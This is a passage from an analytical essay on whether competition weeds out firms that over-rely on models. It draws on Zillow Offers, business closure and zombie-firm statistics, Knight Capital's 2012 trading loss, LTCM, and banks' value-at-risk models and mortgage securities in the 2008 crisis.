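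Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold just over 3,000. In October, it stopped signing new purchases for the rest of the year, blaming a backlog of renovations. On November 2, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had agreed to buy but hadn't yet paid for. Sellers could choose a closing date up to 90 days away, so the losses continued after Zillow stopped making new offers.

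Barton said in the announcement that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated." On the earnings call, he said that returns had been 5.8 percent above break-even in the second quarter and that the company expected them to be 5 to 7 percent below it in the fourth. On a $300,000 home, that is a change from a gain of about $17,000 to a loss of $15,000 to $21,000. Barton said Zillow had set out to be a market maker, which earns fees for trading with everyone, but had ended up looking more like a trader betting on house prices with borrowed money.

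### Did people overrule the algorithm?

Barton blames the forecasts, but shareholders who sued Zillow over what it had told investors allege that managers caused much of the damage by adding money, known as overlays, to the algorithm's prices. According to the trial judge's summary of the allegations, reprinted in *Zillow Group v. Jaeger Cert Petition Appendix* (2026), Zillow started a program called Project Ketchup, under which purchasing managers raised the algorithm's price by as much as 7 percent. Purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. The shareholders also allege that Zillow later admitted overpaying by 5 to 7 percent on average, which is about the size of the overlays.

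The judge was deciding only whether the investors could sue as a group, so the ruling does not establish that their story was true. But there is other evidence for the overlays. In the appeal, Zillow argued that it had not revealed its use of manual overlays until November 9 and 17, 2021, which implies that it had used them. *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021) reports an interview with Stanford's business school in which Amit Seru, one of the economists who worked with Buchak, said that Zillow had bid more for ordinary homes than its algorithm predicted. He said it had also moved into unusual homes, which other instant buyers mostly avoided.

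Inman (2021), a real estate news site, reported a claim by an anonymous employee in southern California that Zillow was buying 74 percent of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives wanted 50 to 60 percent. Barton said on the earnings call that Zillow had bought from only about 10 percent of the serious sellers who asked. The two figures may cover different places, periods and definitions of a request, and the higher one comes from a single person.

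The overlays allegedly reached a maximum of 7 percent, and the average may have been much lower. If the average was close to 7 percent, the overlays could account for nearly all the overpayment, and the algorithm's own prices would have been about right. Falling price growth, adverse selection and overlays would all have increased losses, and the published figures don't separate their effects. A Bank of America analysis reported by Fortune (2021) found that Zillow was listing its Austin homes for an average of 7 percent less than it had paid, which is consistent with any of the three.

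If the overlays were as large as alleged, managers were overruling the model, but this can still be called over-reliance because their changes required the forecasts to be more reliable. An instant buyer's discount is its margin against adverse selection and a market downturn, and the overlays used up that margin. The drive for volume also loosened the limit on how much money depended on the forecasts. Meanwhile, the Zestimate itself may well have been improving. An estimate that was 5 percent too high cost the company almost nothing on Zillow's website, but the same error in a cash offer cost it thousands of dollars.

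### How the losses closed the unit

The error quickly showed up as a loss because Zillow owned the homes. At the end of each quarter, it compared what it had spent on unsold homes with what it expected to get for them, and recorded any shortfall as a loss immediately. Its summer overpayments therefore appeared in the results it announced in November, before it had sold most of the homes. A bank that lends too freely may not see its losses for years.

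The losses didn't force Zillow to stop buying homes. The home-buying segment lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter, but the websites and advertising segment earned $130 million, and the company held $3.2 billion in cash and investments. Investors had also tolerated the unit's losses in earlier years for the sake of growth. Barton told investors that Zillow could have blamed rare events, adjusted its models and carried on, but that it would be "naive" to assume there would be no more surprises. He also judged that a larger version of the business would need too much capital and earn too little on it.

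So the unit closed because its managers came to trust their forecasts less, not because it ran out of money. Outside investors may have hastened the decision. Zillow's market value fell from $48.35 billion in February 2021 to $16 billion that November, according to Lichtendahl and Boatright's *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* (2022). Zillow Offers can't account for the whole fall, which began before the big purchases of the summer. Shareholders also had limited power to force a closure, because Barton and his co-founder held all of a special class of shares that carried ten votes per share.

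Having another profitable business made the decision easier. The parent company survived, and employees were the most directly harmed. RealTrends (2021) put the job losses at about 1,605, a quarter of the workforce. Shareholders may recover some of their losses. Bishop (2026) reports in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* that the company agreed to the settlement in October 2026, subject to court approval. But that money is compensation for allegedly misleading investors, who would have had a much weaker case if Zillow had overpaid for the same homes while fully describing its pricing methods.

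### Why some rivals lasted longer

If competition had favored the instant buyers with the best judgment, the survivors should have been more careful than Zillow in 2021, but the third-quarter figures don't show that they were. According to RISMedia, Opendoor bought 15,181 homes that quarter, 79 percent more than in the quarter before, and sold just under 6,000. Its stock of unsold homes therefore grew by about 9,000, compared with about 6,600 at Zillow. Inman's *IBuyers net record-high sales in Q3 amid skyrocketing purchase volume* (2021) gives a combined total of 27,244 purchases for the four main companies, which leaves about 2,400 for Offerpad and RedfinNow together. Buchak and colleagues suggest that the survivors were more careful, noting that other instant buyers appeared to cut their purchases late that year.

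Opendoor may have priced its homes better than Zillow. It had been buying for four years longer, and Seru thought that it and Redfin had done well in the years his team studied by sticking to standard homes. But the following year, 2022, mortgage rates rose and the housing market weakened. Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion that year, though it stayed in business. Redfin, which had bought far fewer homes, closed RedfinNow that November.

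Whether a company had another business explains this outcome better than caution or the size of its losses. Redfin and Zillow both had other businesses to return to, but Opendoor's whole business was buying and selling homes, so stopping would have meant giving up the company. Its managers had a strong reason to continue for as long as investors' money lasted, whether or not their prices were better than Zillow's.

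## How fast losing firms leave and what remains of them

Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022 and stayed in business, so even a very large loss need not push a firm out of the market. If competition is to remove over-reliance on models, it matters how long losing firms usually last. Official statistics on business closures give a rough upper limit on how quickly they leave, because the statistics also count places that closed for unrelated reasons, such as an owner's retirement.

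### How often American businesses close

In the second quarter of 2025, about 310,000 private establishments in the United States, or 3.3 percent of the total, closed for good, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026). An establishment is a single place of business, such as a shop or a warehouse. This is the latest figure because the bureau waits three quarters to make sure that a closure is permanent. Over the four quarters to June 2025, about 1.2 million establishments closed, or roughly one in eight, but they had only about three employees each and held less than 3 percent of private-sector jobs.

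New establishments close much more often than old ones. The table uses average survival rates for 1994 to 2022 from the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from those rates.

| Age reached | Share of new establishments still open | Yearly chance of closing since the previous row | Years for half to close at that pace |
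|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 67.7% | about 18% | about 4 |
| 5 years | 49.2% | about 10% | about 7 |
| 10 years | 33.9% | about 7% | about 10 |
| 15 years | 25.5% | about 5% | about 13 |

Of the establishments that opened in March 2013, 20.4 percent closed within a year, but only about 8 percent of the remaining ones closed in their tenth year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The pandemic didn't change the pace of closures much. Axios (2025) reported that 51.6 percent of businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 were still open five years later, slightly more than the long-run average.

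A firm can start to over-rely on a model at any age. Establishments at least 21 years old held 57 percent of American private-sector jobs in 2025, up from 49 percent in 2015, according to Grimoldby (2026), in *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments*. If an established company hands its decisions to a bad model, its closure risk is the low risk of its age group plus whatever the model adds.

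Suppose there are 1,000 established lenders, and half of them over-rely on a model. The careful ones have a 5 percent chance of closing each year, and over-reliance raises this to 8 percent. After ten years, about 217 over-reliant lenders and 299 careful ones remain. The over-reliant share has fallen from 50 percent to 42 percent, and after twenty years it is still about a third. This example ignores new lenders and changes in size, but it shows that a practice can still be common after twenty years even if it makes firms much more likely to close.

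Selection can also work by shrinking firms, and for large firms it mostly does. In the first quarter of 2026, firms with 250 or more employees cut about 1.58 million jobs, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only about 3,000 of those cuts to firms that closed. Many of the firms that cut jobs were probably healthy. But a large firm in trouble can lay people off or drop one line of business, as Zillow did, long before it has to close.

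### Why the least efficient firm may not be the first to go

Closures would remove bad practices faster if they fell mainly on the firms that had them. Economists have studied a similar question, whether closures fall mainly on inefficient firms. Most of them measure a factory's productivity by comparing its revenue with the labor, equipment and materials it uses, because business data usually record sales in dollars. But a factory can have high revenue either because it is efficient or because it can charge high prices.

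Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated efficiency from demand by studying industries that make nearly identical goods, such as ready-mixed concrete and white bread, and for which they could observe both quantities and prices. They found that efficient producers tend to charge less, so studies based on revenue had understated how much efficiency helps a plant survive. Strong demand for a plant's product helped it survive more than efficiency did. They concluded that markets select for profitability, which depends on both.

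For example, suppose two concrete plants each spend $9,000 a day. The first makes 100 loads and sells them for $100 each, for a profit of $1,000. The second makes only 90 loads, but it can charge $120 each because it is the only plant on its side of town, so it earns $1,800. If a slump cuts both prices by 15 percent, the efficient plant loses $500 a day while the inefficient one still earns $180.

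If the second plant had trusted a bad demand forecast and wasted $500 a day as a result, it would still have earned more than its rival before the slump, and its owner might never have looked into the forecast. A firm can keep trusting a bad model for as long as another advantage, in this case a good location, covers the waste.

### Large gaps between firms in the same industry

Firms making the same thing often differ widely in productivity, which suggests that competition doesn't quickly remove poor practices. Syverson's (2010) survey, *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th percentile. In China and India, the ratio is more than five to one.

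Part of the productivity gap may come from unmeasured differences, such as better materials or the power to charge higher prices. Still, Syverson reports that more productive firms are more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry that economists have studied. Selection does favor them, but weakly enough to leave a wide gap.

A plant's position in its industry also changes. On average, 60 to 80 percent of its lead or lag carries over from one year to the next, so half of a lag disappears in about one to three years. By comparison, it would take 13 years for half of a group of established businesses to close. Some of this catching up is probably measurement error, since a plant with one badly measured year will seem to recover in the next. But the difference suggests that laggards catch up more often than they close, while other plants fall behind and keep the overall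 spread wide.

Economists disagree about how much market selection contributes to productivity growth. Syverson writes that the movement of business toward more productive plants, including through openings and closures, plays a "substantial" role. Fontanelli (2023), in *Theories of market selection*, concludes that most productivity growth comes from firms learning and that selection plays only a residual role. Both cite the same 2001 research by Foster, Haltiwanger and a colleague. The split between learning and selection depends partly on the period studied and on how researchers count plants that improve and grow at the same time. Neither view supports the idea that firms with poor practices soon disappear.

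Competition acts on whole firms, which can contain both good and bad practices. In *What Drives Differences in Management?* (2017), Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues surveyed management practices at 32,000 American factories. About 40 percent of the variation in these practices was between factories of the same firm. Management practices accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity. If a company has one careless factory and four careful ones, its customers and lenders see only the combined result, and the careless factory may last as long as the company does.

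### Firms that can't cover their interest

Lenders and investors often keep losing firms going for years. Economists use the term "zombie" for a firm that earns too little to survive but doesn't close. In *Corporate zombies*, Banerjee and Hofmann (2020) studied nearly 32,000 listed companies in 14 advanced economies. They counted a firm as a zombie if, for two years running, its profits didn't cover the interest on its debt and investors valued it lower, relative to its assets, than the typical firm in its sector. The second condition leaves out young firms that lose money but have good prospects.

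In the late 1980s, about 4 percent of listed firms met this definition. In 2017, 15 percent did, though they employed only about 5 percent of listed companies' workers. Although these firms had failed a basic financial test and their investors expected little from them, about 25 percent of those that became zombies over the three decades had left the market by the end of the study, and about 60 percent had recovered. After five years, a zombie was only about 7 percentage points more likely than another firm to have gone bankrupt or been taken over.

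Zombie firms also remain zombies longer than they used to. Banerjee and Hofmann, quoted in the post *BIZ* on the German economics blog think beyond the obvious, estimate that the chance that a zombie would still be one a year later rose from about 70 percent in the late 1980s to 85 percent in 2017. At the earlier rate, half of a group of zombies would stop being zombies in about two years, and at the later rate it would take more than four. Recovery is often temporary too. In 2017, a recovered zombie had a 17 percent chance of becoming one again the next year, three times the risk for a firm that had never been one.

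Losing firms can survive partly because banks with little capital may prefer to extend a bad loan rather than admit they have lost the money. Cheap credit also helps. In *The rise of zombie firms* (2018), Banerjee and Hofmann found that lower interest rates tend to raise the share of zombie firms, even after allowing for other causes. Governments can also keep losing firms alive, as several did with banks in 2008.

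Newer counts vary widely because researchers define zombies differently. Herald Business reported a Korean business federation's estimate that 30.7 percent of listed American companies were zombies in 2025, up 9.5 percentage points since 2017. The same analysis put South Korea's share at 27.6 percent. But the Bank of Korea found that 17.1 percent of the country's externally audited firms had failed to cover their interest for three years running at the end of 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Proportion of Marginal Companies Rises Among Both SMEs and Large Corporations* (2025). These figures cover different sets of firms, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier 15 percent. They do all show a rise, however, and Hofmann, Liu and Shim (2026), in *Zombie Firms in Emerging Asia*, also found a significant increase across ten Asian economies between 2005 and 2021.

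A zombie firm may have good forecasts but be in a declining industry. The figures show that a firm can survive for several years without earning enough to pay its lenders. A flawed model usually costs a firm much less than that shortfall. Banerjee and Hofmann also found that zombies slow the growth of more productive firms by tying up workers and capital. This weakens the argument that competition corrects over-reliance on models, which depends on better firms being able to take over the business.

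### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a brokerage and trading firm, handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares before faulty software crippled it on the morning of August 1, 2012. The program at fault, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges and other trading venues. It didn't predict anything, so the collapse was a case of unchecked trust in automation.

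*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the problem to an old function in SMARS called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop buying or selling once a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. The move broke Power Peg, but the fault caused no losses for seven years because nobody was using the function.

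In late July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers, and Knight didn't require anyone to check. When the program opened on August 1, those seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth still had the old code, so the setting switched on Power Peg.

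That server received 212 customer orders and, with no working counter, kept trading long after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

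Knight had several chances to prevent or limit this. From about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. The account where many of the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. The main risk monitor didn't show limits or send alerts, so someone had to notice the problem and know the limit. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers then started making the same mistake.

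Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, and one trading group had a system that automatically shut down some of its strategies if they lost too much. As in the factory survey, the same firm had both good and bad practices.

Knight had also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to make real offers and lost nearly $7.5 million, about a sixtieth of what the firm lost in August 2012. Knight changed that system and added a test-data check to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could send faulty orders.

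By then, a rule already required such controls. The SEC had adopted it in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. Among other things, they needed systems to block erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm over preset financial limits. Knight's compliance staff reviewed its controls and concluded that they met the rule, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate that was supposed to confirm compliance but, by mistake, confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply. So neither the threat of losses nor the rule had led Knight to fix the problem before August.

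### What became of Knight

Knight kept its name for less than a year after its trading loss. Its share price fell by about 75 percent in two days, and within a week a group of investors, including the investment bank Jefferies, the broker TD Ameritrade and the rival trading firm Getco, put in $400 million for a stake of roughly 70 percent. Knight still had its customers and its market share, so the business was worth buying even though its controls were poor. Most of the cost fell on the existing shareholders, who now owned a much smaller part of the company.

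On July 1, 2013, Knight's parent company and Getco merged to form KCG Holdings. Another trading firm, Virtu Financial, bought KCG in 2017 for about $1.4 billion. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, stayed through the rescue and left around the time of the merger. But much of the business and its staff continued under the new owners.

There is better evidence of why the practice might have changed than of whether it did. The new owners had an obvious reason to fix the controls, and so did the regulator. In October 2013, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty, in the first case under the 2010 rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, limited its trading and responded to emergencies. The penalty was tiny compared with the $460 million loss, but a loss doesn't specify which practices to change.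 After losing $7.5 million in 2011, Knight had fixed only the exact problem that caused that loss.

Knight's near-collapse also did not directly harm other firms with the same weaknesses. A competitor with equally poor controls but a more careful technician would have lost nothing that morning and might have gained some of Knight's customers. It could have adapted after seeing what happened to Knight, but only if its managers noticed they had the same problem.

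### Long-Term Capital Management and its successors

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) failed because it trusted its models too much. It was an American hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and wealthy people. John Meriwether, the former head of bond trading at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, founded it in 1994 with several former colleagues. Its partners included Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on pricing options.

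LTCM used models to find closely related investments, such as two similar government bonds, whose prices had moved unusually far apart. It bought the cheaper one and bet against the more expensive one, expecting the gap to close. The gaps were small, so it borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile. At the start of 1998, it had about $4.7 billion of its own capital and had borrowed about $125 billion. A loss of 1 percent on its assets would have cost more than a quarter of its capital, and a loss of 4 percent would have cost all of it.

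In August 1998, Russia defaulted on part of its debt. Investors around the world rushed into the safest and most easily traded assets, and the gaps that LTCM expected to narrow widened. It lost about $4.6 billion in less than four months. In September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together the fund's main trading partners, and 14 banks and securities firms put in about $3.6 billion of their own money for 90 percent of the fund. The Federal Reserve lent nothing. The firms recovered their investment with a small profit and closed the fund in early 2000.

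The rescuers made a profit, which suggests that many of LTCM's forecasts of where prices would eventually settle weren't badly wrong. Its mistake was to borrow as if price gaps couldn't widen much before they closed. Under competition, that mistake brought the firm down quickly, after about four years of mostly excellent returns.

By the end of 1999, however, Meriwether and several other former LTCM partners had raised $250 million for a new firm, JWM Partners, which used many of the same strategies but borrowed less. Scholes co-founded another fund, Platinum Grove Asset Management, the same year. Investors evidently thought the partners' skills were still worth paying for, and they had some reason to, since the rescuers had made a profit.

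JWM grew to manage about $3 billion by 2007. Then another financial crisis widened the same kinds of price gaps, and JWM's main fund lost 44 percent between September 2007 and February 2009. Meriwether closed the fund in July 2009. Platinum Grove also lost heavily and stopped investors from withdrawing money in late 2008.

LTCM lost about 90 percent of its capital in 1998, so the smaller loss at JWM fits the idea that its managers had learned to borrow less. But the two crises were different, and two failures are too few to tell how much of the improvement came from lower borrowing. Knight's business carried on under other owners without the Knight name. LTCM's business closed, but its managers kept using models to bet on price gaps with borrowed money, somewhat more safely, for another decade. After JWM closed, Meriwether started a third fund.

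## Bank risk models in the 2008 crisis

LTCM failed in 1998 because it borrowed as if prices couldn't move far against it. By 2007, several of the world's largest banks were making a similar mistake with American mortgages, on a far larger scale. The crisis is a better test of market selection than the failure of a single firm, because many competing firms faced the same shock and some had relied on their models much less than others. Government rescues complicate the test because they kept many of the losing firms in business.

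### How value at risk works

The banks' main measure of trading risk was value at risk, or VaR, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If a bank's 99 percent VaR is $20 million, it should lose more than $20 million on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. Banks call these days exceptions. Large banks began using VaR in the early 1990s, partly because it sums up the risk of thousands of investments in one number.

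Suppose a trading desk's daily results follow a bell curve centered on zero, and their standard deviation, a measure of the typical daily swing, has been $10 million in recent calm years. On a bell curve, 1 percent of results fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the center, so the desk's 99 percent VaR is $23.3 million. Then markets turn rough and the true standard deviation triples to $30 million, but the bank keeps using its old estimate. A loss of $23.3 million is now only 0.78 standard deviations from the center, so losses exceed the VaR on about 22 percent of days. The desk has about 55 of these exceptions a year instead of two or three, and the average loss on those days rises from about $27 million to about $40 million. VaR does not show this rise in the average loss because it does not measure how far losses go beyond the threshold.

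Banks used value at risk (VaR) to limit how much risk their traders could take. If a desk has a VaR limit of $23.3 million and prices become half as volatile, it can double its investments without breaking the limit. Its investments are then at their largest when the calm ends. Jorion (2009) points out in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* that the daily volatility of US share prices averaged only 0.7 percent from 2004 to 2006, and that many financial institutions entered 2007 with heavy debts as a result.

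Regulators relied on VaR too. Under international rules from the late 1990s, a large bank could use its own VaR model to calculate how much capital it needed to cover trading losses. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before lenders suffer any. The bank multiplied its one-day VaR by the square root of ten to get a ten-day VaR, then by at least three as a margin for error. The desk in the example would need about $221 million in capital.

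If a bank had more than four exceptions in a year, the last multiplier rose, to a maximum of four. If the bank still hadn't updated its estimate after 55 exceptions, the desk would need about $294 million in capital, a third more than before, even though its risk had tripled.

### Why mortgage securities looked safe

The most damaging investments were securities backed by American home loans, many of them subprime, meaning made to borrowers with weak credit records. A bank would pool thousands of loans and sell claims on the payments in slices. The bottom slice took the first losses, and the top slice lost money only after all the slices below it were wiped out. Rating agencies, which grade how likely a debt is to be repaid, gave the top slices their highest grade, AAA.

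Whether the top slice deserves that grade depends on how likely borrowers are to default together. Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 10 percent chance of default, and the top slice loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is less than 0.1 percent. Now suppose house prices have a 90 percent chance of continuing to rise, in which case 5 percent of borrowers default, and a 10 percent chance of falling, in which case 55 percent default. Each loan still has a 10 percent chance of default overall, but the top slice now has about a 10 percent chance of losing money, more than a hundred times the earlier figure.

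An analyst with data only from years of rising home prices would see 5 percent of borrowers default and no sign that defaults tend to happen together. Jorion explains that the rating agencies had similarly fitted their models to a period of rising home prices, so they underestimated how closely defaults were linked and gave too many securities the top grade.

Banks then repeated the process by pooling slices of many mortgage securities and cutting each pool into new slices, called collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. The safest slice of a CDO, called "super-senior," ranked above even the other AAA slices. But a nationwide fall in house prices would damage most of the securities in the pool at once, so the second round of pooling gave much less protection than it seemed to.

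Jorion compares owning a super-senior slice to selling insurance against a housing slump. The owner collects a small, steady income and loses nothing until house prices fall far enough, and then losses mount quickly. The price of such a slice therefore barely moved before 2007, so a VaR model based on that history will show almost no risk.

### Exceptions in 2007 and 2008

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) uses confidential daily records from five large US banks. Before June 2007, the banks' losses almost never exceeded their value at risk (VaR). Their VaR figures were about twice as high as their trading results justified, partly because those results included fees, which VaR leaves out. From June 2007 onward, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7 to 4 percent of days at three of the banks, about 5 percent at the fourth, and about 10 percent, or 25 days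 a year, at the fifth.

So these banks' margin seemed comfortable, but it was suited only to calm conditions. Their risk estimates were also slow to adjust, because they came from one to five years of past prices and each new day of turbulence changed them little. If the desk in the earlier example takes its VaR from the worst 1 percent of the past 750 days, then three months after volatility triples its VaR will have risen to only about $35 million, when it should be about $70 million. Losses will still exceed the desk's VaR on about 12 percent of days.

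O'Brien and Szerszeń found that a simple formula based only on each bank's past trading results, with more weight on recent swings, had fewer exceptions in the crisis than the banks' own models. But it tended to overreact after a single very bad day. In a later version of the research, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (2017), they report that the banks' VaR figures became too high again after the crisis.

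Some firms published their own counts. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, an article in the trade magazine Risk, gives the number of exceptions at five firms for the third quarter of 2007. The expected numbers in the table are for a quarter of 63 trading days.

| Firm | VaR level | Expected exceptions | Reported exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | about 3 | 3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | about 3 | 5 |
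| Bear Stearns | 95% | about 3 | 10 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | less than 1 | 7 |
| UBS | 99% | less than 1 | 16 |

Lehman Brothers had exactly the expected number of exceptions and went bankrupt a year later, while UBS had by far the worst record and still exists. *Exceptions to the rule*, another article in Risk, concludes that exceptions were useless for predicting which banks would fail. One reason is that a VaR model covers only what the bank puts into it. Much of Lehman's trouble came from commercial property, which rarely changes hands and has no daily market price.

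Poor forecasts were common, however. The consultancy McKinsey reports that many banks had more than 30 exceptions over 2007 and 2008, when three to five would have been normal. UBS had 29 in 2007 alone, according to Jorion, who concludes that its risk management system was flawed. If returns followed a bell curve, 29 exceptions in a year would mean that the bank's true volatility was nearly twice its estimate.

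### What UBS trusted

UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, wrote off about $42.8 billion on mortgage-related and similar securities by the middle of 2008. That April, it published a report to shareholders explaining the early losses. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed the report's main conclusions after a separate investigation.

UBS had thought of itself as cautious. After losing money on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, it preferred securities it could sell quickly to loans it couldn't, and it repeatedly turned down requests to take more risk in lending to heavily indebted companies. Even its move into American asset-backed securities began as a precaution. According to the shareholder report, quoted in the blog post *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds*, the bank's credit controllers lowered their rating of Japan in about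 2002. The team managing the bank's emergency cash reserve then had to cut its holdings of Japanese bonds and began buying the American securities. By June 2007, it held $30 billion of them and assumed it could sell them within a month at an acceptable price. It couldn't, and the bank wrote off about $2 billion on the reserve.

The largest losses came from super-senior slices, the top slices of CDOs. A UBS trading desk created CDOs and sold the lower slices to investors, but it kept most of the super-senior ones because they paid too little interest to attract buyers. UBS also bought super-senior slices from other banks. By the start of the crisis it held about $50 billion of them, and it later wrote off $21.7 billion.

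UBS treated these slices as adding nothing to VaR and left them out of its main risk reports, for two reasons. It modeled them as if they were ordinary AAA corporate bonds, which Jorion calls "an act of blind faith in the credit rating." It also assumed that its hedges, contracts meant to pay out if the slices lost value, had removed the remaining risk.

But some of the hedges covered only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses. Suppose a bank owns $1 billion of super-senior slices with a hedge that covers the first 4 percent. If the slices lose 20 percent of their value, the bank loses $200 million and the hedge pays $40 million, leaving a $160 million loss on a position that the risk report had shown as zero. A cap on the face value of the slices would have limited the damage without any forecast, but most of the bank's business lines had no such cap.

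UBS's internal auditors warned a risk committee that a AAA-rated CDO could lose its protection quickly in a falling market, but the commission found no evidence that anyone followed this up. The committee asked for a detailed study of the investment bank's positions, which was finished only after the crisis had begun. The bank's researchers published gloomy analyses of subprime loans, although they didn't expect AAA securities to suffer. Staff had considered harsher assumptions for the bank's stress tests, which estimate losses under extreme conditions, but rejected them as unrealistic. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, Risk's summary of the shareholder report, the teams buying mortgage securities were asking for higher limits in 2007.

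The commission found no evidence that UBS's managers had knowingly taken reckless risks to earn bigger bonuses, or that its risk controllers had noticed the danger and ignored it. The people who built up the positions believed that the bank's risk controls were sound. UBS's losses therefore seem to be a fairly clear case of over-reliance on models, although the bank's ambitions for growth made people less likely to question them.

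### How better-prepared firms used similar models

Few sources measure how well a bank's trust in its models matched their accuracy. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) comes closest to doing so. In November 2007, the group of French, German, Swiss, British and American financial regulators interviewed senior managers at 11 of the largest banks and securities firms to find out why some had lost much more than others.

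Most of the firms used VaR, and most said it had worked roughly as expected. The firms that did better used it alongside other measures, including the total face value of their holdings, and changed their assumptions as markets changed. Firms that did worse tended to accept the results of their main system without checking them against other tools or expert judgment. Some had assigned zero risk to hedged positions, as UBS did.

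The firms that performed better also doubted the ratings on complex securities, so they had staff examine the underlying loans. Some asked their own consumer-lending divisions whether more borrowers were defaulting, then adjusted their CDO business accordingly. Others sold a small part of a holding to find out its market price. Firms with larger losses often kept valuing super-senior slices at or near full price while the underlying loans deteriorated. They assessed credit risk themselves elsewhere in their businesses, but for these securities they sometimes relied on the rating agencies.

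The better performers therefore had more time. Some identified the main risks by mid-2006, when they could still sell or hedge cheaply. Other firms didn't discuss the risks at a senior level until 2007, when it was becoming too late.

When the supervisors judged the firms' practices, they already knew which firms had lost money, which makes it easy to credit the firms that did better with good judgment. They studied only 11 firms, named none of them and finished before the worst of the crisis. They also noted that some managers had understood the risks and accepted them, so a large loss did not always mean that a firm had trusted its models too much.

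*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), a larger study, avoids some of these problems by scoring 72 American bank holding companies on how strong and independent their risk management was before the crisis. The score depended on whether a company had a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid the officer was compared with other executives, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Companies with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008.

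Companies with higher scores also had smaller share-price falls on their worst days. A score one standard deviation higher went with falls about 11 percent smaller. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score went with falls 5 to 13 percent smaller, depending on the method.

These differences are modest, and stronger risk management may not have caused them. Cautious banks may be more likely both to appoint powerful risk managers and to avoid dangerous investments. Ellul and Yerramilli tested this explanation in several ways and concluded that general caution couldn't account for the whole pattern, but they acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to separate. The link between strong risk management and smaller holdings of risky mortgage securities also disappeared once they fully controlled for each company's size. Their score measures the power of the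 people who are supposed to question the models, so it is only indirect evidence about calibration.

### Why competition didn't act sooner

Many of the firms that trusted their models too much were growing before 2007. If competition had been correcting over-reliance, they should have been losing ground. Merrill Lynch earned a record profit of about $7.5 billion in 2006, and UBS's investment bank had record results that year. Lehman's assets grew from about $410 billion at the end of 2005 to about $690 billion two years later, when it also reported a record annual profit.

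Ellul and Yerramilli found that companies with stronger risk management earned better share returns during the crisis but not in normal years. This fits the survival calculations for Nora and Paul, in which a forecaster who is wrong only about rare events can stay ahead for a very long time.

Competition may have made the problem worse. UBS wanted its investment bank to overtake its direct competitors, and when managers decided that its bond business was falling behind, they tried to catch up. The Senior Supervisors Group found that firms with large unexpected losses had typically been under short-term pressure to expand quickly or to defend a leading market position. In July 2007, Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, said of the pressure to keep financing company takeovers, "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance." Prince resigned that November after Citigroup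 announced heavy mortgage losses.

A bank that stayed out of super-senior slices had little to gain from its caution until the slices lost value. Suppose a bank earns 0.2 percent a year on $50 billion of the slices, after interest on the money it borrowed to buy them. That is $100 million a year in profit that rivals without the slices don't earn. While the slices hold their value, the bank reports higher earnings and can use the extra money to pay its traders more or expand. If the slices then lose as much as UBS's did, the loss equals more than 200 years of that profit.

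Some firms stayed out or left early. According to the Swiss commission, some of UBS's competitors began to cut back their mortgage business in the third quarter of 2006. They gave up about a year of income by doing so. If the boom had lasted five more years, their shareholders might have lost patience before events proved the firms right.

### What became of the firms

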